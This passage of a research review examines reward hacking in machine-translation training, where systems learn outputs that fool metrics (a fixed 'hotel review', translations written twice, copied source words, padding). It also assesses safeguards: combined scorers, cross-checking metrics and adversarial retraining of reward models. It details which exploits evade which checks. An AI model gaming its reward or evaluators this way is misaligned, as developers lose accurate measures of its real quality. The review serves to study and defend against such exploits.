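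For Japanese, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, but the raters were almost evenly split. On adequacy, the trained system won 26% of comparisons and lost 29%. Fifty comparisons per language are too few to rule out a moderate loss of quality. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the systems trained on COMET and UniTE scored lower on BLEU because they translated more freely.

COMET and UniTE are also regression metrics, and training on them didn't collapse in any translation direction. But other regression metrics have failed in training. *Mending the Holes* gives many examples of bad translations that MetricX scores too highly when used without a reference, and reports that such errors lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

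Yan and colleagues prevented BLEURT's collapse by pairing it with COMET, which also counts against premise 2. If the hotel review exploited a weakness common to all regression metrics, adding another regression metric shouldn't have helped.

One defense of the premise is that each regression metric has its own gaps because each was trained on different data. This is reasonable, but it makes the premise a claim about training data. The regression formula allows almost any exploit, and the ratings in the training data determine which ones remain.

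In Yan and colleagues' experiments, metrics with related underlying models tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the model matters as well as the paradigm. However, BERTScore fell sharply when training on BLEURT collapsed, so an exploit that works on one metric doesn't necessarily work on another that usually agrees with it.

### How the six metrics differ

The table lists the other differences that could explain Yan and colleagues' results. The step ranges show when the metric used for training peaked across translation directions.

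| Metric | Paradigm | Underlying model | Trained on ratings | Compares hypothesis with | Steps to peak | Collapses, into English | Collapses, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Matching | None | No | Reference | 0–200 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BERTScore | Matching | RoBERTa or BERT | No | Reference | 50–300 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BARTScore | Generation probability | BART; multilingual BART out of English | No | Reference; source out of English | 550–1,950 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
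| BLEURT | Regression | BERT | Yes | Reference | 100–5,750 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| COMET | Regression | XLM-RoBERTa | Yes | Source and reference | 300–800 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| UniTE, both forms | Regression | XLM-RoBERTa | Yes | Reference, with or without source | 350–800 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

BARTScore is the only metric in the table from its paradigm and the only one built on BART, so the table can't show whether the paradigm or BART made it fail. Its variant, underlying model and inputs also change with the target language.

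The most informative comparison is between BLEURT and the reference-only form of UniTE. They share the same paradigm and inputs, and both were trained on human ratings, but only BLEURT collapsed. Something else must have caused the collapse, such as the underlying model or the specific training data.

The two forms of UniTE differ mainly in whether they use the source. Neither form collapsed, but adding the source made the loss in BLEU larger in all three directions out of English and smaller in all three into English. The effect of the source therefore seems to depend on the language.

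Language is in turn confounded with the amount of data used to train the translation systems, which was smallest for Chinese and largest for German. The number of steps is hard to interpret because it is partly a result of the exploit. When a system learns to exploit a metric, its score keeps rising and therefore peaks later.

### Exploits that exist and exploits that training can reach

An exploit exists if some text scores well above its real quality. It is reachable if training can lead a particular system to produce that text. Shu and colleagues use "reachable" more narrowly, for the candidates that a method such as beam search finds with the system's current weights. Training changes those weights, so an exploit can become reachable in their sense as training proceeds.

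BLEU hardly changed when Yan and colleagues trained on it, but Jon and Bojar's search found many ways to exploit it. The table shows average results for searches that could use the reference. UniTE started at 0.300.

| Metric the search maximised | Words it could use | Metric before | Metric after | UniTE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Those in the 40 translations | 30.1 | 68.9 | 0.064 |
| BLEU | A list of English words | 30.1 | 54.0 | −0.249 |
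| COMET | Those in the 40 translations | 0.500 | 0.887 | 0.582 |
| COMET | A list of English words | 0.500 | 0.837 | 0.474 |

When the search optimized BLEU, it more than doubled the BLEU score in one case, while the UniTE score fell steeply. When it optimized COMET, the UniTE score rose on average but fell for many individual sentences.

A search can exploit BLEU by fitting its output to one known reference. A trained system can't do this for new sentences because it doesn't see their references. It can only learn exploits that it can derive from the source or that work for any source, as the hotel review does. Matching metrics reward similarity to a particular reference, so most of their exploits are probably of little use to a trained system.

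The full stop is an exception, since it scores well on BERTScore against almost any reference. Premise 3 may explain why training on BERTScore still didn't collapse. Beam search ranks candidates by probability, and a working translation system is unlikely to put a lone full stop among its twelve best translations of an ordinary sentence.

But the full stop may also earn a lower reward in translation than in summarisation. It probably scores lower than a typical translation, so minimum risk training would usually reduce its probability even if it appeared among the candidates.

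Training on BERTScore also seems unlikely to shorten a translation gradually until only a full stop is left, because cutting words off the end of a single-sentence translation lowers its score. This isn't true of summaries, so a summariser trained on BERTScore would be a harder test of the metric than a translation system.

Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), in *BERTTune*, also trained translation systems on BERTScore without a collapse. Instead of scoring finished translations, they gave BERTScore's language model a mixture of word embeddings at each position, weighted by the probability of each word:

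ē_j = Σ_i p_ij × e_i

Here e_i is the embedding of word i, and p_ij is the probability that the system gives word i at position j. With this mixture, the training algorithm can calculate directly how changing the probabilities would change BERTScore, without first having to generate a good candidate.

The best of their three methods raised BERTScore from 77.56 to 78.32 for German to English and by 0.02 to 0.41 points in the other three directions, two of which were from English. BLEU also rose slightly in all four. On the German-to-English validation data, the scores peaked in the second pass through the training data and had returned to their starting level by the fourth.

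However, this experiment can provide little evidence about the full stop. During training, the system predicted each word from the preceding words of the reference, so its output had as many positions as the reference and could never have been a one-word translation.

Premise 3 needs some qualification, because an exploit can start out very improbable. In Choshen and colleagues' simulations, a token that didn't start among the four most probable gained hardly any probability, even after a million steps. But when a model was trained on BLEURT, the hotel review became its most frequent output within a few thousand steps.

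As Choshen and colleagues point out, the simulations covered one context at a time. A real system shares weights across sources, which favors a universal output. The hotel review may also have developed from phrases the system already produced, with each step raising BLEURT a little.

The outputs training can reach also depend on how it chooses candidates. Kiegeland and Kreutzer sampled less likely tokens more often by flattening the probabilities, and training then moved more of the reference's tokens out of the lowest ranks. The same change could let training find more exploits, so COMET and UniTE may have resisted exploitation partly because Yan and colleagues used beam search. Even with wide sampling, though, Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that their methods would fail with an untrained system, because it would never produce a translation that earned any reward.

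### Whether generation-probability metrics are the most exposed

Premise 4 has a plausible mechanism. Training can only reinforce text the system produces, and the system mostly produces text to which it assigns high probability. If the metric's model also assigns that text high probability, the highest-scoring exploits are among the easiest for training to reach.

Shu and colleagues compared the four best candidates for each sentence and found very little correlation between the translation system's own probabilities and either BLEU or BLEURT scores. If the premise is right, the correlation should be clearly higher for BARTScore, but they didn't measure it.

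Yan and colleagues' results fit the premise. Five of the six runs with BARTScore collapsed (the exception was Finnish-to-English), compared with two of the other 36. But the six runs aren't independent tests of the paradigm, because they all used versions of the same metric.

BARTScore was also among the least biased metrics in Sun and colleagues' tests. A paradigm that is especially vulnerable to one problem can therefore be relatively resistant to another.

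Training on metrics that don't use generation probability can also produce repetition. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) used minimum risk training with a score called SIM, which averages the embeddings of a sentence's word pieces and compares the result with the reference's average by cosine similarity. Like BERTScore, SIM compares embeddings without using generation probability or human ratings, but it doesn't pair tokens. In early experiments, systems trained on SIM learned to write long sentences, often with repeated words.

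The arithmetic explains why SIM didn't prevent this. Each word piece has a fixed embedding, so writing a sentence twice leaves the average unchanged and SIM gives the doubled sentence the same score. Wieting and colleagues therefore multiplied SIM by a length penalty, where |r| and |h| are the lengths of the reference and the hypothesis:

Penalty = ( e^(1 − max(|r|, |h|) / min(|r|, |h|)) )^0.25

A hypothesis twice as long as the reference gets a penalty factor of e^(−0.25), or 0.78. With this penalty and some ordinary likelihood loss mixed in, the trained systems got the best human ratings for translation from Czech, German and Russian. Repetition was still a serious problem for Turkish. The Turkish system was the weakest to begin with, at 14.5 BLEU. Wieting and colleagues suspect that their score works best when a system already translates reasonably well. A weak system may also produce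 repetitive text more readily, as premise 3 would suggest.

SIM and BARTScore belong to different paradigms, but both average over the tokens of the hypothesis without checking its length. This averaging may explain repetition more precisely than the paradigm does. Rewards based on a model's own confidence also fit this explanation. They use generation probability in both cases, but averaging led to repetition, while multiplying led to very short outputs.

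The evidence supports a narrower claim than premise 4: a score that averages the log-probabilities of the hypothesis's tokens is vulnerable to repetition unless something else limits length. To test the broader claim, researchers could repeat Yan and colleagues' experiment with PRISM and with a version of BARTScore that sums the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. If PRISM also produced repetition, BART would no longer be a likely cause. If the summed version of BARTScore didn't, averaging would be the better explanation.

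## Safeguards: combining scorers, cross-checking them and retraining them

If scorers mostly overrate different outputs, a reward that combines them should be harder to exploit. Yan and colleagues used this approach to prevent BLEURT's collapse, pairing it with BERTScore or COMET. Developers can also check a trained system with metrics not used in its training, or retrain the scorer on the outputs the system learns to produce. These safeguards have all helped in experiments, but they leave some exploits open and can introduce new ones.

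### High scores for text that isn't a translation

*Mending the Holes* deals with languages that have few translations. Its training data contain only source texts, so the reward had to come from quality estimation. The project used MetricX-24 and converted its penalty to a score from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). During training, the project found several kinds of output that both MetricX and xCOMET overrate. The table shows four outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics that the system was supposed to translate into Chinese.

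| Output | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Chinese translation with added content | −2.05 | 81.06 |

The paper gives the xCOMET score of the English paraphrase as −99.19, but xCOMET scores can't be negative, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint. The paraphrase translates nothing, yet it lost about as much as a translation with three minor errors, which count for one point each. In another example, an English paraphrase lost only 0.66 points. A translation from French that should have been in German but was in Italian lost 0.35.

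A system can exploit MetricX and xCOMET by writing its translation twice. Both metrics read their input texts joined together, with or without a reference, so the second copy can serve as a reference that matches the first perfectly. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on quality estimation alone, did this in every output, but two models with 8 billion parameters did not.

Larger models learned other exploits. In some translation directions they repeated the source text, and a quality-estimation model can give that output a perfect score.

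### Adding word alignment and a language check

The repair, a training method called WALAR, adds two scorers to MetricX. One checks whether the words of the source and the hypothesis correspond. It gets an embedding for each token from BGE-M3, a model that covers more than 100 languages, and compares every source token with every hypothesis token. A softmax turns each token's similarities into shares that add up to 1, and two tokens count as aligned if each has a share of more than 0.001 for the other. With a aligned pairs, m source tokens and n hypothesis tokens, the alignment score is

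P = a / n

R = a / m

A = 2PR / (P + R)

This is a matching metric much like BERTScore, but it counts pairs instead of averaging similarities, and it compares the hypothesis with the source.

Suppose a source and its translation have 20 tokens each, with 16 aligned pairs. P, R and A are then all 0.8. If the system adds 12 tokens of invented content that align with nothing, P falls to 0.5 and A to 0.62. WALAR multiplies A by 20, so the padding lowers the score by 3.7 points, more than MetricX deducted for any output in the table. Omitting part of the source from the translation lowers R in the same way.

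However, the alignment score can also be exploited. If a system copies the source, every token can align with the identical source token, so A can reach 1, higher than the real translation's 0.8. The score compares the output with the source, which, unlike a reference, a trained system always sees and can copy.

A language check deals with complete copies. WALAR uses GlotLID, a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages, and gives any output in the wrong language −25, whatever its other scores. But a system can still copy a few difficult words into an otherwise correct sentence. In the example, replacing the four unaligned tokens with the source words they should translate could raise A from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 4 points. *Mending the Holes* reports that the alignment score can encourage such mixed-language output and that GlotLID alone often misses it. WALAR therefore uses a second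 program, MaskLID, to find passages in another language and mask them before computing the alignment. The complete reward is

r(x, y) = −25, if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × A(x, y′), otherwise

Here x is the source, y is the output, and y′ is the output after masking. MetricX still scores the unmasked output, so masking removes the bonus for copied words but not any credit they receive from MetricX.

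### What each part contributed

The project trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translation model, with three versions of the reward to see what each scorer added. The BLEU and xCOMET columns show averages for translation from seven languages. Outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible xCOMET score. The references averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | BLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Tokens per translation |
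|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| All three scorers | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |

The language check stopped the collapse, but BLEU remained below its starting level until the alignment score was added. The paper attributes the lower score to padding, but that can't be the whole reason, because the original model's translations were even longer and had a higher BLEU score.

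xCOMET gives a different picture. It was slightly higher without the alignment score, so a developer who looked only at xCOMET would have left alignment out. The project chose the weight of 20 by BLEU, partly because training on one neural metric can inflate others. On the validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 lifted BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX worsened and xCOMET fell by about one point. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20, so more alignment isn't always better.

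In the main test of 1,414 language directions, WALAR raised LLaMAX's average BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. Ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge not used in the reward, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. BLEU also rose for the two other models, by 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.96 for TranslateGemma-4B.

People compared translations that LLaMAX produced before and after training. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The gains therefore appear to be real, at least in these two directions.

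When references exist, BLEU can serve as the second scorer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (*Translation with Thought*, 2026) trained language models to reason before translating, and first used COMET or CometKiwi as the only quality reward. The neural score rose while BLEU fell quickly, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and copied source words. When they rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both rose.

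This shows that the combined reward prevented the original divergence, but it is weaker evidence that the translations improved. Ye and colleagues measured quality by averaging BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, two of which also made up the training reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.27 on this average, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 65.40.

### Why related metrics rise together

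In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when a system is evaluated with a metric that influenced its output, or with a related metric. The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for training or selection. To test this precaution, they had the translation model Tower-v2 generate 20 candidates per sentence, then used different metrics to choose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The table shows the results for English to German. MetricX is a penalty here, so lower is better.

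| Metric used to choose | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61 | 68.19 | 84.90 | 71.87 | 86.45 | 1.71 |
| BLEU | 42.07 | 67.53 | 84.68 | 71.45 | 86.23 | 1.76 |
| COMET | 39.99 | 66.94 | 86.21 | 72.86 | 87.52 | 1.49 |
| BLEURT | 39.29 | 66.44 | 85.20 | 74.26 | 87.09 | 1.44 |

Choosing translations by COMET score improved all four neural scores and lowered both overlap scores. Someone who selected with COMET and evaluated with BLEURT would conclude that the translations had improved.

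A simple model shows why part of such a gain can be false. Suppose a COMET score is the sum of the translation's true quality, an error that COMET shares with BLEURT, and an error specific to COMET. A BLEURT score is the sum of the same quality, the same shared error, and an error specific to BLEURT. If these four parts are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error, the two metrics have a correlation of 0.75.

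When COMET is used to pick the best of 20 candidates, the chosen candidate's COMET score is on average 2.64 points above the mean. This gain divides in proportion to the variances, with 1.32 points coming from quality, 0.66 from the shared error and 0.66 from COMET's own error. BLEURT doesn't contain COMET's own error, so it rises by only 1.98 points. That still overstates the improvement in quality by 50%, even though BLEURT wasn't used in the selection. A metric that shared no errors with COMET would rise by 1.32 points, which matches the improvement in quality.

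Pombal and colleagues attribute the shared errors of neural metrics to similar training data and architectures. For English to Chinese, they found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations, the same as in the example. But a correlation can come from shared errors or from both metrics measuring quality well. COMET correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with xCOMET (0.62), yet selecting translations by COMET score raised xCOMET by 0.7 points and lowered chrF by 3.5. A low correlation on ordinary translations is therefore not enough to show that a metric is a good independent check.

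The inflation doesn't always extend to related metrics. Choosing translations by COMET raised BLEURT in three of the four directions tested but slightly lowered it for English to Chinese. LLM judges are also affected. For Chinese to English, choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the score from another judge, InstructScore, while COMET and chrF fell.

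Interference was milder when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from 10 million either at random or by a quality-estimation metric. For English to Chinese, each metric used for selection gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But most metrics also scored training on metric-selected data as better than training on randomly selected data, so some of the improvement was probably real.

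### Correcting an inflated score

Human ratings show the same problem. In the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not by human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues developed MintAdjust to correct COMET's scores for translations that COMET helped to choose. It replaces each of these scores with the prediction of a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. Its training translations come from a system that didn't use COMET to choose its output. The method needs no human ratings.

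For example, suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of the other four scores usually get a COMET score of 84. If a translation with that combination gets 88 from COMET, MintAdjust replaces the 88 with about 84. This removes COMET's own error but not errors that COMET shares with the other metrics, because those errors also affect the other four scores.

The table shows how well each method agreed with people when comparing Tower-v2 with other systems, using WMT's measure for system comparisons. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

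| Method | All systems | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust improved on the uncorrected COMET score by only 0.0001 across all systems and by 0.0071 among the strongest. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX was slightly worse than keeping COMET, even though COMET had been used to choose the translations. Switching to chrF was much worse still. A metric that shares few errors with COMET can still measure quality too poorly to replace it.

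Agreement across all systems rose more, to 0.8656, when the forest used only metrics that require a reference and learned from all the other systems' translations. But Pombal and colleagues found this combination by comparing several versions with the human ratings, so it may not be the best one for another competition.

### What disagreement between metrics can reveal

Yan and colleagues detected collapses by comparing the metric used for training with the others. The results on interference suggest that this check can miss an exploit that raises related metrics together and can also give false alarms.

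In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models of five sizes write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and used CometKiwi to choose one. For English to Icelandic, many of the chosen translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, all the neural evaluation metrics rose, even those that had a reference, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. Comparing the neural metrics with an overlap metric therefore revealed an exploit that comparing them with one another would have missed.

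For English to Japanese, by contrast, a developer who relied only on overlap metrics would have rejected a real improvement. On BLEU and chrF++, a smaller model never overtook a larger one, however many candidates it generated. But when four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages per model, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rating rose from 44.66 with one candidate to 67.42 with 1,024, above the 60.22 of the 14-billion-parameter model with one candidate.

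The organisers of WMT25 used more scorers but faced the same difficulty. For most language pairs, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* averages five scores: two from LLM judges, one each from MetricX and xCOMET, which are given references, and one from CometKiwi, which is not. The judges' prompt names the target language, which should help them catch fluent output in the wrong language. But some teams had used the same judging method as a reward, and the organisers acknowledge that learned metrics tend to agree with one another.

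For English to Egyptian Arabic, the equally weighted average ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. Shy-hunyuan-MT did much better on all three learned metrics, but GPT-4.1, one of the judges, scored Gemini higher, at 84.5 against 75.0. The learned metrics may have overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, or GPT-4.1 may have given higher scores to translations that resemble its own. Equal weights don't resolve this, because an error shared by the three learned metrics counts three times. Disagreement between different kinds of scorer is therefore a reason to have people read the translations.

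### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

A scorer that is accurate at the start of training can become unreliable as the system changes. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. The reward model had learned to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the original Qwen model, and did so in 99.5% of test pairs.

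Despite this accuracy, the system learned during reinforcement learning to add content that wasn't in the source, while the reward kept rising. It ended up worse than a system trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. GPT-4o's ratings of the outputs also clearly diverged from the reward. Li and colleagues explain that the reward model had been trained only on the original system's mistakes, so it couldn't judge the new ones. It could have told the translations in each original pair apart by any consistent difference between GPT-4o and Qwen, even one that had little to do with quality.

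RIVAL therefore trains the translator and the reward model in turn. For a source x, let π(x) be the translator's output, s(x) a translation by a stronger system or a person, and r the reward. The two models pull the following difference in opposite directions:

D = average of r(x, π(x)) − average of r(x, s(x))

The translator is trained to raise D by earning a higher reward, and the reward model is trained to lower D by separating the two kinds of translation more clearly. At the start of each round, the current translator produces fresh examples for the reward model. Some examples from earlier rounds stay in the training data so the reward model keeps learning from old mistakes as well as new ones.

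On the subtitles, GPT-4o rated the original system's accuracy at 2.52. Three successive versions of the translator scored 2.69, 3.28 and 3.06, so retraining helped at first, but the last round reversed some of the gain. The CometKiwi score rose slightly in that round, from 66.27 to 66.49, despite the drop in GPT-4o's rating. GPT-4o isn't an independent judge, though, because the reward model had learned to favour translations written by GPT-4o.

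Li and colleagues suspected that comparisons with stronger translations leave the system too much freedom. For news translation, they gave the reward model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score without seeing the reference. The table shows English-to-Chinese results with and without this addition.

| Version | BLEU, comparisons only | CometKiwi, comparisons only | BLEU, with predicted BLEU | CometKiwi, with predicted BLEU |
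|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| First | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Second | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Third | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With comparisons only, BLEU fell in each later round while CometKiwi rose, the same ambiguous pattern seen when a neural metric chooses translations. Adding the predicted BLEU score improved both metrics in every round. The final system also beat one trained directly on reference translations, which scored 38.77 on BLEU and 71.39 on CometKiwi. Retraining therefore worked best when combined with a second scorer of a different kind.

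The improvement didn't carry over to languages outside the training data. On English-to-German translation, the final system scored 25.25 BLEU, compared with 27.23 for the original. Training directly on references lowered the score more, to 22.16.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can also retrain a scorer before any system has exploited it, by creating attacks themselves. Tamber and colleagues did this for reward models and for two kinds of search-engine scorer, including rerankers, which rate how relevant a passage is to a query. For each training text, they made an altered version, for example by misspelling words or inserting an unrelated sentence. They then added a penalty whenever the altered text outscored the original:

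Penalty = max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

If a misspelling raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty.

They tested the scorers with several attacks. In the editing attacks, a search changed a bad text over up to 512 rounds and succeeded if the text scored higher than a good one. One search made simple changes to letters and words, and another used the scorer's gradients to choose replacements. The insertion attack added an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeded if the score rose at all. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Because success was defined differently for editing and insertion, only figures in the same column are comparable.

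| Scorer | Extra training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 94.2 | 97.9 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 23.0 |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 0.32 |
| Reward model | None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 2.33 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 1.79 |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 0.03 |
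| Reward model | Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 0.03 |

Training rerankers against one kind of attack didn't protect them against the other. Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits, while training on simple edits made insertions slightly more successful. The results were better for reward models, where training on inserted text also gave some protection against edits.

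Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, but no scorer resisted every attack. A third search replaced words with plausible alternatives suggested by a language model. It still succeeded in 97.0% of cases against the combined reward model, down from 99.3% before the extra training, but needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

The extra training also helped when Tamber and colleagues used the reward models to train chat assistants. Gemini 3 Flash preferred answers from an assistant trained with a more robust reward model in 46.5% of comparisons, against 42.5% for one trained with the ordinary model. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original assistant, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The assistants trained with robust reward models also tended to drift less, which is consistent with fewer exploits. But the advantage in quality is small, and only one LLM judge rated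 the answers.
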